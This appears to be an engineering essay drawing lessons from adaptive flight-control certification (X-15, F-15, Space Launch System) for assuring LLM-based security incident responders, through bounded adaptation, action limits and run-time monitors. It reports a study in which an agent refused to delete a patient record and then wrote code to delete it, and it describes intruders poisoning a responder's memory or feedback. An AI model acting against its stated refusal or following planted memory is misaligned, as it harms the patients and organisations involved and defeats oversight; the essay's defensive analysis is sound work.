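# Assuring LLM-Driven Security Response: Lessons from Certifying Adaptive Flight Control

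## Why a controller that learns defeats ordinary verification

Security teams usually respond to an intrusion by following fixed, written procedures, and some are now replacing these with systems in which a large language model chooses the steps case by case. Aerospace engineers met a similar problem when they tried to certify flight controllers that learn in flight. To certify a controller, its developers have to give a regulator enough evidence, before it enters service, that it is safe. Engineers responded with limits on what a controller may learn, independent monitors and trusted fallbacks. Some of these methods also suit security systems, but there an intruder may be trying to defeat them.

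A flight controller compares what the pilot has asked for with what the aircraft is doing, and moves the control surfaces to close the gap. Its gains set how far the surfaces move for a given error, such as how many degrees the tail surface moves for each degree per second of unwanted pitching. Gains need to vary during a flight because a surface has to move a long way to have any effect in thin or slow air, while the same movement in dense, fast air could overstress the airframe. How difficult the controller is to certify depends on who chooses the gains and when.

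### Settings computed in advance

The established answer is gain scheduling. Engineers design a conventional controller, work out a set of gains for each of a finite number of flight conditions, and store the sets on board. In flight, the computer looks up the set that matches the current airspeed, altitude and configuration. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, notes that at any one condition this is an ordinary fixed controller, so a test team can verify each set by simulation and flight test at its own condition. This is still considerable work. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, says there are often as many as 30 schedules, each needing certification, and engineers must also manage the transitions between them.

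A security team's playbook library works in much the same way. A playbook is a written, fixed sequence of conditions and actions for one kind of incident, such as a phished password, and SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software runs it across the team's tools. The team can rehearse each playbook on a test network before it goes live, and the same steps will run in a real incident. The analogy is loose in one respect. Flight conditions lie on continuous scales, so gains verified at 300 and 350 knots will probably serve at 325. Incidents don't lie on such scales, so having one playbook for a phished password and another for a poisoned software update gives little assurance about an incident that mixes them.

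Schedules and playbooks cover only the conditions someone listed in advance. Jacklin points out that a schedule covering every degree of wing loss or control failure would need infinitely many entries. A playbook library has the same problem when an intruder does something new. This is the appeal of an LLM responder, a system in which a large language model (LLM) proposes or carries out the response case by case.

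### One update rule

An adaptive controller deals with unlisted conditions by changing its own parameters in flight. Jacklin gives the typical form:

new weight = old weight + f(error)

The weights are the controller's adjustable numbers, the error is the gap between the intended result and the actual one, and f is the learning algorithm. If f takes a tenth of the error, a weight of 2.0 and an error of 3 give a new weight of 2.3, and an error of −1 on the next cycle lowers it to 2.2. If two identical aircraft fly for an hour, one through turbulence and one through calm air, the same software will hold different weights in each, and the two aircraft will move their tails differently in response to the same gust.

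The learning rule can also fail when the code is correct. A correct set of weights may not exist, or there may be many. To determine six weights feeding one output, the algorithm needs at least six independent observations, and two accelerometers on the same wing that register the same motion provide only one. Once the controller flies well, the error shrinks towards zero, and either learning stops or the algorithm starts fitting measurement noise and the weights diverge. Engineers can add a small continuous disturbance to keep the controller learning, but this makes the flight less steady.

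*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes learning from scheduling by this feedback. A lookup table changes the controller's behaviour only by selecting parameters that analysts settled beforehand, whereas an adaptive system in effect continues its own design in service, using the aircraft's actual responses. As a result, according to the study, engineers can predict an adaptive system's performance only if they know its learning history, while they can predict a conventional system's performance, to some degree, for any given configuration and condition.

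That condition is enough to defeat ordinary testing. A test case pairs an input with the output a correct program must produce. Here the output also depends on the current weights, which depend on every error since learning began. A tester cannot infer the weights from the outputs alone, because different sets of weights can give the same output today and different outputs tomorrow. There is also no limit to the number of histories an aircraft might have had. The tester can specify the expected output for a history staged in the laboratory, but a pass is little evidence that the controller will behave correctly after a different history. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) shows that this violates civil certification's assumption that developers have completely specified and verified correct behaviour before operation.

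### The loss of X-15-3

The loss of an X-15 shows this problem outside the laboratory. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968 after release from a B-52 bomber. Of the three built, only X-15-3 carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell. The MH-96 adjusted a single gain for each axis: pitch, roll and yaw. It raised the gain until the loop driving the tail surfaces began to tremble at its own natural frequency, then held it there, on the principle that the highest stable gain gives the crispest control. A filter isolated the tremble and a circuit compared its size with a fixed reference. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive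 Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the resulting signal as

y = |G(s) δ| − k

where δ is the controller's output, G(s) the filter and k the reference. A positive y lowered the gain and a negative y raised it. This is the update rule again, with excess tremble as the error.

The X-15's adaptive flight control system worked well for years. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports only two persistent failures that affected performance in 65 flights, and credits the system with better handling during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. Its designers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance, which is the main attraction of adaptive control.

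But that one tremble was the gain changer's only information about the aircraft, and other signals could imitate or hide it. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe errors in both directions. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some of the filtered frequency, so they could push the gain too low. A large, slow signal could drive the electronics to the end of their range (saturation) and mask the tremble, so that the gain climbed past the stable limit. The loop would then oscillate harder until the actuators were moving as fast as they could, and the oscillation would sustain itself, which engineers call a limit cycle. On 15 November 1967, the gain went both too low and too high in under five minutes.

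*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that Major Michael Adams launched at 10:30:07, aiming for about 250,000 feet. At 10:31:07, near 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in a wing-tip pod began arcing and put noise on the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required environmental testing of the probe, which they did not regard as flight-critical.

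The noise kept driving the gains down. The aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain low in the atmosphere, but the MH-96 also used its average gain to control the small rocket thrusters that steer an aircraft at high altitude, where the air is too thin for tail surfaces. It armed the thrusters when the gain rose above 90 per cent and disarmed them when it fell below 60. According to Thompson and Welsh, they were off for nearly all of the ballistic arc. No cockpit indicator showed this, and by bad luck the thrusters had just rearmed each time Adams had a scheduled manoeuvre to fly, so the aircraft responded.

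Adams did have other kinds of warning. He reported computer and instrument malfunction lights at 10:31:28. Over the next two minutes, a wing-rocking manoeuvre overshot, the aircraft's heading drifted slowly, and he lost his pitch and roll dampers. Ground control saw erratic telemetry but told him he was in "real good shape." At 10:33:05 he switched to a separate left-hand stick that fired the thrusters directly. His main attitude instrument was in a special precision mode, but he apparently read it as if it were in normal mode, so his corrections turned the nose further from the flight path. At 10:34:01, with the aircraft roughly sideways to its direction of travel, he reported a spin.

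During the spin, his large control inputs and the high rotation rates masked the tremble, and every gain rose to its maximum. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, inverted and diving into thickening air, where it needed much less gain. At 10:34:37 the pitch loop entered a limit cycle, driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The X-15 used the same surfaces for roll, so Adams lost effective control of both pitch and roll. He did not reduce the gain by hand; nothing in the cockpit indicated that he should, and the motions and g-forces were severe. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams died in the break-up or on impact.

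### How far the adaptive system was to blame

Later analysts agree about the last seventeen seconds but differ over the preceding three and a half minutes. Dydek and colleagues, a team from MIT and Boeing, simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, stayed about 15 degrees off, left its planned path near the peak and spun, with the gain in a limit cycle. They concluded that the adaptive gains were inadequate once the dynamics had moved away from those the designers assumed. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft recovered, and they even claim that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have returned safely with such a controller. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010),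 their journal article, is more cautious, examining how controller and aircraft "might have led" to the instability. The replacement controller it describes combines gain scheduling with a stability proof and an allowance for saturated actuators.

Later NASA analysts blamed a much wider set of causes. Barshi and colleagues hold that arcing in unqualified equipment set off the accident, and that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. They count the MH-96 among the contributing factors because it had a known tendency to limit-cycle near maximum gain and its design let its own failure interfere with the pilot's control. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise list failures of electrical power, instrumentation and flight control, along with oversights in the design of the pilot's interface.

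The NASA account rests on better evidence than the one by Dydek and colleagues. The 80 per cent loss is a modelling assumption. Dydek and colleagues took flight-recorder data to be unavailable and worked largely from the radio transcript, although Thompson and Welsh had already published traces of altitude, attitude, actuator position and pitch gain from the flight. The simulation described in the conference paper has four control inputs (thrust, two tail surfaces and the rudder). It has no thrusters, so it leaves out their disarming, which Thompson and Welsh place near the start of the trouble. It also did not reproduce the overshoot in the wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. The promise of 200 safe flights therefore applies only to this model.

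None of this excuses the adaptive system. Its gain was at one point too low, which disabled the thrusters, and at another too high, which broke the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh refuse to blame the loss on adaptation alone, but they write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved." They also write that the system "functioned as designed," which should worry a certifier more. The MH-96 had met every requirement of its performance specification in acceptance flights, so more testing against that specification would have produced more passes.

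### The certification gaps, and whether an LLM responder shares them

Jacklin, an engineer at NASA, went looking for the exact points where the paperwork of certification breaks down. The yardstick was DO-178B, guidance on airborne software from the standards body RTCA that developers generally treat as a set of FAA requirements. Of the 25 items Jacklin draws from it, 19 are no harder in kind for adaptive software. The other six are:

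- software performance requirements
- software requirements, including derived ones
- the verification plan
- test cases and procedures
- the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which sets out for the regulator how the developer means to comply
- software life-cycle data

The last two are difficult largely because the other four are, and because engineers have no settled procedures for designing and testing adaptive systems.

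Adaptation first causes problems when engineers write the requirements. For a fixed controller, they can require a certain gain margin and phase margin, meaning the extra gain or delay the loop will tolerate before it goes unstable. Those margins lose their meaning when the gains keep changing, which leaves engineers with only a broad goal such as "recover from damage." An LLM responder has the same problem even if it doesn't learn. A playbook's requirement can be tested, such as "disable this account within sixty seconds of this alert." But two competent analysts could disagree about whether a response met the requirement to "contain the intrusion with as little disruption as possible."

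For Jacklin, the main difficulty in verification is showing that the learning algorithm converges on correct values, stably and fast enough. An LLM whose weights stay fixed in service does not have this problem, but it is still hard to test. Jacklin objects that simulation requires too many combinations. Ten parameters at five values each already mean almost ten million runs, and a sparser grid leaves large regions unexplored. An LLM responder reads alerts, log lines, emails and tickets. These text inputs cannot be arranged on a grid at all, and a small change of wording can change the response.

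Some developers of airborne software argue that existing methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B, whether or not the software is adaptive. Jacklin partly agrees, since developers can certainly write the documents DO-178B calls for, but the standard has no measure of whether their contents are adequate. The FAA and the engineers it designates make that judgement, and they had no approved adaptive controller to compare with. A company deploying an LLM responder has a similar problem, because it can write a test plan quickly but will find it hard to know how much testing is enough.

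Jacklin found no adaptive controller, other than gain scheduling, that the FAA had certified for civil airspace by 2008. Eight years later, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that adaptive systems had been effective in industrial plants and missile guidance but had not been used in civil aviation. These sources do not cover the decade since April 2016.

### What a stability proof can promise

If testing cannot cover the cases, a proof might. The usual tool is Lyapunov's second method. Let x be the aircraft's departure from steady flight, and let it evolve as ẋ = Ax, where the matrix A sums up how the aircraft responds. Now look for a function V(x) that is positive whenever the aircraft is away from steady flight and falls as it moves. V acts like stored energy draining away, and if such a function exists the aircraft must settle. The common choice is V = xᵀPx. To find the matrix P, an engineer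 picks a positive-definite matrix Q and solves

AᵀP + PA = −Q

Jacklin's first objection is that P depends on A. If a collision takes off part of a wing, A changes and the proof no longer applies to the aircraft. The second is that the proof guarantees that the system will eventually settle, but not how soon. A system obeying ẋ = −0.001x, with time in seconds, passes the test with V = x², yet it needs about eleven and a half minutes to halve a disturbance, and X-15-3 had seventeen seconds. An engineer can calculate the rate separately if A is fixed and known, but when the controller is learning, the rate depends on the errors it encounters. Speeding up the learning is also dangerous. Jacklin reports that fast convergence produces instability when there is measurement noise and unmodelled dynamics.

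Newer proofs blunt the first objection. Dydek and colleagues model a damaged aircraft as

ẋ = Ax + BΛ sat(δ) + d

where B describes how the controls act, Λ is an unknown loss of control effectiveness, sat(δ) the command cut off at the actuator's known limit, and d a constant disturbance. Their controller does not need to know Λ. It does need the damage to take that form, however, and Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks it "almost impossible to state useful damage assumptions." Did the piece come off cleanly, or is it still attached and flapping?

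Jacklin considers it highly possible that Lyapunov analysis will never provide the assurance certification needs, partly because few engineers outside the specialism can follow it, and expects certification to rely more on high-fidelity simulation. Rushby, by contrast, thinks advanced control theory could solve the stability problem, but sees a more stubborn obstacle in the fact that an adaptive controller is not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm, whatever anyone proves about it.

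This argument can barely be applied to an LLM responder, because a company network has no matrix A. One could let V be the number of compromised machines and require it to fall, but no equation relates an order to isolate a server to the count a minute later, and the intruder can push the count back up. Security response does not yet have a model that would support even the incomplete proofs available in aviation.

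### Random, opaque and changing

Rushby's complaint about determinism conflates three separate properties, a confusion found throughout the subject. Jacklin also refers to the "non-determinism" of adaptive flight control. Wilkinson and colleagues tried to define the word but dropped it after finding that an adaptive system may or may not be deterministic, depending on where and how it uses feedback.

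A system with random output can give different results for the same input, even when it starts in the same state. An LLM assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software around it commonly uses them to pick one at random. Operators can set the software to always pick the most probable piece instead, which makes the output largely repeatable but not necessarily good.

Opacity means that nobody can trace an output back to a stated reason or requirement. Wilkinson and colleagues describe it in neural networks that developers train during design and do not change afterward. Developers still cannot provide the link from requirement to code that DO-178B requires, because the structure of such a network bears little or no resemblance to the process it models.

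Change over time means that the system testers examined is no longer the system in use. This is the property the update rule creates.

| System | Random output | Opaque | Changes in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-scheduled controller | No | No | No; it selects among fixed settings |
| MH-96 on X-15-3 | No | No | Yes |
| Neural network fixed after design | No | Yes | No |
| LLM responder, frozen, without memory | Usually | Yes | No |
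| LLM responder with memory of past incidents | Usually | Yes | Yes |

The MH-96's logic consisted of a filter, a comparison and a motor. It was deterministic, and any competent engineer could have explained it. It still reached a state its designers had not considered, because it changed over time and relied on a signal that other things could imitate. X-15-3 is therefore a good precedent for an LLM responder that keeps learning in operation, but a poor one for a frozen responder, whose problems are opacity and randomness.

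Freezing the model only stops it from changing over time. This is useful because test results continue to apply to the system that was tested. Wilkinson and colleagues contrast systems that select a predefined response with systems that refine their own parameters, and a frozen LLM does neither. Unlike a playbook, it composes responses that nobody wrote down beforehand, so it does not meet the requirement for complete specification in advance, even though it does not learn.

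"Frozen" also has to cover more than the weights. Many LLM systems keep notes on earlier cases, or search a store of past incidents and add what they find to the text the model reads. Each closed incident then alters how the responder handles the next one:

new memory = old memory + f(incident)

Although the weights have not changed, the tester again faces the problem of learning histories. The same thing happens, less visibly, when a supplier replaces the model without changing its name or an administrator edits the standing instructions. An intruder who can cause incidents can also write part of the learning history. The X-15's designers never had to consider that danger, since they had to deal only with turbulence and a faulty motor.

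## Limiting what a system may learn, how fast and when

Engineers cannot test an adaptive controller against every history it might have, but they can restrict the settings it can reach. If a gain cannot leave a certain range, and the aircraft is safe at every value in that range, it matters much less which value the controller learns. Bounded adaptation applies this idea by limiting what a system may learn, how fast, and under what conditions.

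### Five safety objectives

Wilkinson and colleagues turned the idea into five safety objectives, with one example of an adaptive flight controller in mind. The first, which applies during development, is to ensure that the learning algorithm is stable and converges. Developers write down the assumptions behind their stability proof, for example that the aircraft responds in proportion to its controls. They also set the flight conditions in which the algorithm may operate, the values it may learn and the longest time it may take to converge.

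The second objective is to ensure all this stays true in flight. Range limiters keep both the inputs and the learned values within set bounds. A monitor checks for lost convergence, a broken assumption or a shortage of computing time, and starts a recovery procedure if it finds any of these.

Next, the adaptive algorithm should control the aircraft only when appropriate. That calls for engagement conditions, for example a health-monitoring system that has detected damage. Switching the algorithm in or out should not jolt the aircraft either, which is the fourth objective, and the usual device is a fader:

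command = (1 − a) × conventional command + a × adaptive command

Here a rises gradually from 0 to 1. Suppose the conventional controller commands 4 degrees of tail movement and the adaptive one commands 10. An abrupt switch moves the tail 6 degrees at once, while a two-second fader moves it at 3 degrees per second. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest letting the algorithm learn before it takes control, so that no one has to shake the aircraft afterwards to train it.

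The last objective is to stop the algorithm from learning noise once the aircraft is flying well. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues regard switching the learning off from time to time as an ad hoc fix that is very difficult to verify. A simpler method is a dead band, which makes the algorithm ignore any error below a fixed size.

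Even with these limits, ordinary testing cannot cover every value a system might learn. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a learned value is a real number, so even a narrow range contains infinitely many of them. The range does, however, give analysts something definite to analyse.

### A bounded update for one gain

Let k be the gain, e the error, Δt the time between updates and γ the learning rate. An unlimited rule adds γeΔt to k at every update. A bounded rule has three steps:

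1. If the size of e is no more than the dead band d, the change is zero. Otherwise it is γeΔt.
2. Cut the change so that it lies between −rΔt and +rΔt, where r is the rate cap.
3. Add the change to k, and cut the result so that it lies between the permitted minimum and maximum.

Suppose a gain starts at 1.0, must stay between 0.5 and 2.0, can change by at most 0.1 per second and is updated ten times a second. A faulty sensor then reports a constant error of 50. With γ at 1 and no limits, the gain jumps to 6 at the first update. With the limits, it rises by 0.01 per update, reaches 2.0 after ten seconds and stops there. If the fault drives the gain down instead, the gain reaches 0.5 in five seconds.

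The dead band had no effect here because the false error was far outside it. The rate cap gave a pilot or a monitor ten seconds to notice, but it applies equally to faults and real damage, so a damaged aircraft that needed a gain of 2.0 would also take ten seconds to reach it.

Only the interval of allowed values limits how far a parameter can eventually move, and it protects the aircraft only if every value inside it is safe. The MH-96, the adaptive controller on the X-15-3, also had a maximum gain, and the aircraft broke up with the gain at that maximum.

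An adaptive parameter must still stay within an interval. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) shows that a small, bounded disturbance can drive such a parameter up without limit while the control signal stays bounded, so someone watching only that signal could miss the drift. The standard remedy is projection, which holds each parameter within limits fixed in advance. Nguyen notes that the aircraft then follows commands less closely, and that stability can still be a problem if damage changes the aircraft substantially.

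### The F-15: a limit that blocked the right lesson

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project used limits of this kind in 2006 flights of a heavily modified F-15. A fixed controller provided most of the control. Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections, and a learning rule adjusted their weights 80 times a second.

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe a maximum size for each weight and a dead zone on each learning input. The team flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set the dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors they recorded.

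Another safeguard, the floating limiter, acted on the networks' commands instead of their weights (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*). A command could change at any rate within a small window, which could drift slowly to follow it. If the command stayed at the edge of the window for too long, or crossed a fixed outer boundary, the research system disconnected. This allowed the aircraft to make a large, slow correction for a damaged tail while preventing a software fault from suddenly driving a control surface to full deflection.

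It took up to 14 switch and button presses to engage the networks with a failure selected. The control room approved each selection beforehand and checked it afterwards.

For the main test, software froze the left half of the horizontal tail at its current position or 2 or 4 degrees from it. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling with and without adaptation, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

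Adaptation generally improved the pitch response. With the tail frozen 2 degrees off, one pilot found that adaptation made the aircraft less sluggish, and flight data showed about 30 per cent less unwanted roll when he pitched. The other pilot rated precise tracking at 3 with the same failure and no adaptation. With adaptation, he gave it worse ratings of 4 in pitch and 7 in roll because he had run into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft rocking.

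To find the cause of the oscillation, the engineers put the final weights from the flight into a linear model of the aircraft and varied them. The largest contributor was a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch command. Another weight, in the roll network, could have cancelled the oscillation if it had grown from 0.15 to its limit of 0.50. It didn't grow because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. The team had added the dead zone to prevent bad learning, but it also blocked this useful correction. A smaller dead zone would have let the correction through, along with more of the noise. When the tail was frozen 4 degrees off, the same pilot had no oscillation because the roll weight had happened to grow.

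Every weight was within its limit, but the combination of their values caused the trouble. This is a serious weakness in limits set one weight at a time. Nine weights with ten settings each have a billion possible combinations.

The ratings deserve some caution because there were only two pilots, and they were learning too. One rated the aircraft with a frozen tail and no adaptation at 6 and 5 for the two parts of the task, then gave the same failure 3 and 3 on a later flight. The floating limiter has a better record. Bomben and colleagues report that it caused no unnecessary disconnections in normal flying and only a few in aggressive flying. They also admit that the adaptive system needed a lot of tuning, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure."

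### From the F/A-18 to the Moon rocket

NASA's next experiments gave the controller less to learn. Miller (2014), in *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)*, reports ten flights of an F/A-18 in 2011 with a much simpler adaptive controller, which improved handling about as much as the F-15's had. The flights also exposed several ways the pilot and the controller could work against each other, and the team identified design fixes for them.

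Six more F/A-18 flights in 2013 tested the adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe a design that leaves a conventional gain-scheduled controller in charge and multiplies its commands by an adaptive gain k. In simplified form, k changes according to

(1/c) dk/dt = Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1)

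The signal yₑ grows when the rocket fails to follow its reference model, and it raises the gain. The signal yₛ grows when the commands contain vibration, and it lowers the gain. The designers took this second idea partly from the X-15. Kₑ and Kₛ are fixed weightings, and c sets the speed. The last term, called leakage, pulls k back towards 1, so the controller gradually loses what it has learned unless fresh evidence supports it. If k has reached 1.4 and both signals vanish, k falls to about 1.15 after 1/c seconds and keeps falling towards 1.

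In the early design cycles, k could range from 0.5 to 2.0, so the adaptive part could at most halve or double a command. Control engineers write this as ±6 decibels, a customary safety margin for gain. The version that flew also had lower and upper limits, but VanZwieten and colleagues give them only as symbols, without numerical values.

Because k has limits, engineers could examine the rocket's stability without predicting what the controller would learn. In a two-year assessment, they checked a simplified model with the control gains scaled to their minimum and maximum. They then used the circle criterion to test whether any variation within the allowed range could make the rocket unstable. In simulation, the adaptive gain also gave the rocket an average of 5 decibels more margin, so it could tolerate a further gain error of nearly 80 per cent.

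Research software made the F/A-18 respond in pitch like the much heavier rocket, and the controller flew 95 rocket-like trajectories. Miller reports that the controller adapted very little when nothing was wrong, improved tracking when something was wrong, and held a simulated structural instability to a limited oscillation.

The flights also revealed weaknesses. When engineers deliberately provoked a real bending vibration in the fuselage, the controller damped it, but the gain overshot and began to oscillate, which let the vibration return. When a pilot steering by hand needed more response, the algorithm treated his quick stick movements as vibration and lowered the gain, the same confusion that Thompson and Welsh had described on the X-15. Limits on k keep it within a permitted range, but the algorithm can still move it in the wrong direction within that range.

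The uncrewed Artemis I mission carried the controller into space on 16 November 2022. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the gain generally stayed within 10 per cent of 1, except in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds after lift-off, when the boosters were burning out unevenly. Even then, it stayed well within the range simulations had predicted. The roll gain varied more than expected, which engineers later attributed to friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel.

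The rocket flew again on 1 April 2026, this time with four people aboard. Boeing's *Artemis II moon rocket launches historic mission* (2026) reports that the core stage separated about eight and a half minutes into the flight, but a successful ascent does not show how far the gain moved.

Artemis I is good evidence that the controller does no harm on a healthy rocket. The claim that it could save a failing one rests on simulation and F/A-18 flights. According to Nguyen, civil regulators had not certified any adaptive flight controller by January 2018.

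### Where an LLM responder changes

An LLM responder has no single gain to limit because it can change through at least five channels. The security team does not control all of them.

| What changes | Can the team freeze it? | Can the team keep versions? | Can the team limit the rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's model | Only if the provider offers a fixed version or the team runs the model itself | Only if the provider identifies each version | No; a new model arrives whole |
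| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples, such as past incidents) | Yes | Yes | Partly, by limiting training runs and examples |
| Standing instructions | Yes | Yes | Edits can be spaced out, but one edit can have a large effect |
| Stored memory and retrieved cases | Yes, by making the store read-only | Yes, with dated copies | Yes, by limiting new entries per day |
| Thresholds tuned on analysts' feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes |

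Freezing everything gives testers a system that doesn't change, but the responder then can't learn that, for example, the finance server moved last week. Most teams will want to allow some change in memory, and the aviation limits suggest practical rules for it. A team could forbid new entries while an incident is open, since the intruder may be producing the evidence, and save a case only after an analyst has closed it. It could also copy the leakage in the rocket's controller by deleting each entry after 90 days unless someone renews it.

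It is much harder to limit how much a provider's update changes the system's behavior. The team can send only a tenth of incidents to the new model at first, which limits how many incidents the change affects but not how different the new model is. The team also has to decide whether the update requires new approval.

Measurements of drift need to separate these channels. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) studied drift within a single task. They gave seven language models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and let each work for up to ten turns. The agents kept earlier results during a task but carried no memory between sessions.

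In one run, an agent asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun" refused, calling the request unethical and illegal. It then read the database file several times before writing code to remove the record. In another run, an agent correctly calculated an average profit, then kept repeating the calculation until it ran out of turns. Yu and colleagues saw both patterns in several models.

The experiment used only four tasks, and its models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The scoring was also strict, counting even reading a file as a violation on a task the agent should have refused. The experiment shows that an agent's actions can differ from its stated intentions within ten turns. It does not measure how often this happens in current models or how months of accumulated memory would affect it.

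A team can measure how much new memories change its own responder's actions. It keeps 200 past incidents as a test set, freezes everything except the memory, and replays the set each week with the latest copy of the store. Because LLM output is usually random, it also needs to replay the set twice with the same copy. Suppose the responder's first action differs in 6 incidents between those two runs, and in 21 between last week's memory and this week's. The difference of 15 is a rough estimate of how many first actions the new memories changed. Analysts can read the 21 incidents and judge whether the changes were improvements.

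### A threshold that behaves like a gain

The aviation method transfers most directly to thresholds. Suppose a responder disconnects a laptop from the network without human approval when a detection score reaches 0.95. Analysts mark each decision as right or wrong, and software adjusts the threshold accordingly. The team sets a floor of 0.90 and limits changes to 0.01 a week. If all the feedback pushes the threshold down, it takes at least five weeks to reach 0.90 and then stops there.

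The team can work out the floor's effect in advance by replaying old alerts. If 40 laptops scored at least 0.95 last quarter and 70 scored at least 0.90, the lower threshold would have disconnected 30 more. If the business could tolerate that, the floor is acceptable, and the team doesn't have to predict what the analysts will say.

The threshold also needs a ceiling. An intruder who floods the analysts with false alarms can push it up until a real intrusion no longer triggers a response. With a ceiling of 0.98, that attack raises the threshold for three weeks and then stalls. A dead band also helps. If the software ignores any week with fewer than 20 verdicts, one mistaken click in a quiet week doesn't move the threshold.

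All of this assumes that a score of 0.95 keeps its meaning. If the LLM itself produces the score and the provider updates the model, an alert that used to score 0.85 might now score 0.96. The responder would then disconnect more laptops even though the threshold had not changed. The limit on the threshold therefore works only while the model is also frozen.

The feedback can drift too. The F-15 pilots got used to a broken tail and rated it more favorably. Analysts may likewise get used to a responder's recurring mistakes and stop marking them as wrong.

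### Why the limit has to move to the actions

Limiting the threshold and the rocket's gain is useful because engineers can calculate what happens at the limit. If the scheduled controller commands an engine to swivel 2 degrees, a gain between 0.5 and 2.0 produces a swivel of 1 to 4 degrees, and engineers have a model of how 4 degrees affects the rocket. On the F-15, separate limits on many weights gave a much weaker guarantee, though the linear model let the team find the weight responsible for a problem.

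Nobody has a comparable model for the weights of an LLM. A team could limit the change in each weight during fine-tuning to 0.1 per cent, but it could not calculate how that would affect the choice between disconnecting a server and leaving it alone. The choice is also all or nothing, so a small change in probability can reverse it. Suppose the LLM gives "wait" a probability of 0.51 and "disconnect" 0.49, and the software always takes the likelier option. If 0.02 shifts from "wait" to "disconnect", the software disconnects the server. If that server holds a hospital's drug records, the result is an outage.

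Limits on text don't reliably limit behavior either. A rule that memory entries must be under 20 words would allow "DB-7 is a test server, disconnect it freely," which would be disastrous if DB-7 runs the payroll. Deleting "not" from an instruction changes only one word but can reverse its meaning, and the same policy text can have opposite effects on two models. A model's own statement of what it will do also doesn't restrict it. For example, the agent that refused to delete a patient's record then tried to delete it.

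Instead of limiting weights, developers can limit how far the model's output probabilities move. Some fine-tuning methods penalise departure from the old model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that no event's probability changes by more than √(D/2). If D is 0.02 for a given incident, the probability of disconnecting the server has changed by at most 0.1.

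That does limit behaviour, and a team that can obtain these probabilities should use the limit in testing. But it holds only for the inputs on which someone measured D. The training penalty usually restrains an average over training examples, and an intruder will supply an input that is not among them.

So for an LLM responder, the firm limits should apply to its actions. The F-15's floating limiter likewise restricted the command, whatever the networks had learned. A security team can do the same by allowing, say, five automatic disconnections an hour. The responder can then disconnect at most 40 machines in an eight-hour night, however badly its memory has drifted. This cap has the same drawback as the cap on a gain, since it also slows the right response to a fast-moving attack.

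The other objectives carry over in the same form. Engagement conditions become a list of incident types that the responder may handle alone. The fader becomes a gradual handover, in which a new version only makes recommendations for a month, then acts on laptops, and later on servers.

A count is a crude limit because it treats all machines alike. Disconnecting forty laptops would inconvenience their users, but disconnecting one server that checks everybody's passwords could lock out the whole company. Rocket engineers can calculate how much more effect a 4-degree engine swivel has than a 1-degree one, but a security team has to work out for itself how much harm each action could do on each machine, and write that into the limits before the responder is allowed to act.

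## How a monitor and a fallback keep an untrusted flight controller safe

The danger of a command depends on the situation, which a fixed limit ignores. A steep dive is harmless at 20,000 feet but fatal at 2,000, and a limit strict enough for low altitude would needlessly restrict the aircraft higher up. Run-time assurance checks each command against the aircraft's current situation. A monitor predicts where the primary controller's next command would take the aircraft, and if the aircraft could not recover from there, a simpler, trusted fallback takes over. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the fallback, but they can leave much of the primary controller unverified, whether it is a neural network or a human pilot.

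### Sha's Simplex architecture

The best-known form of run-time assurance, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to change control software without stopping the machinery. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a better way to run a process. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to change them had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

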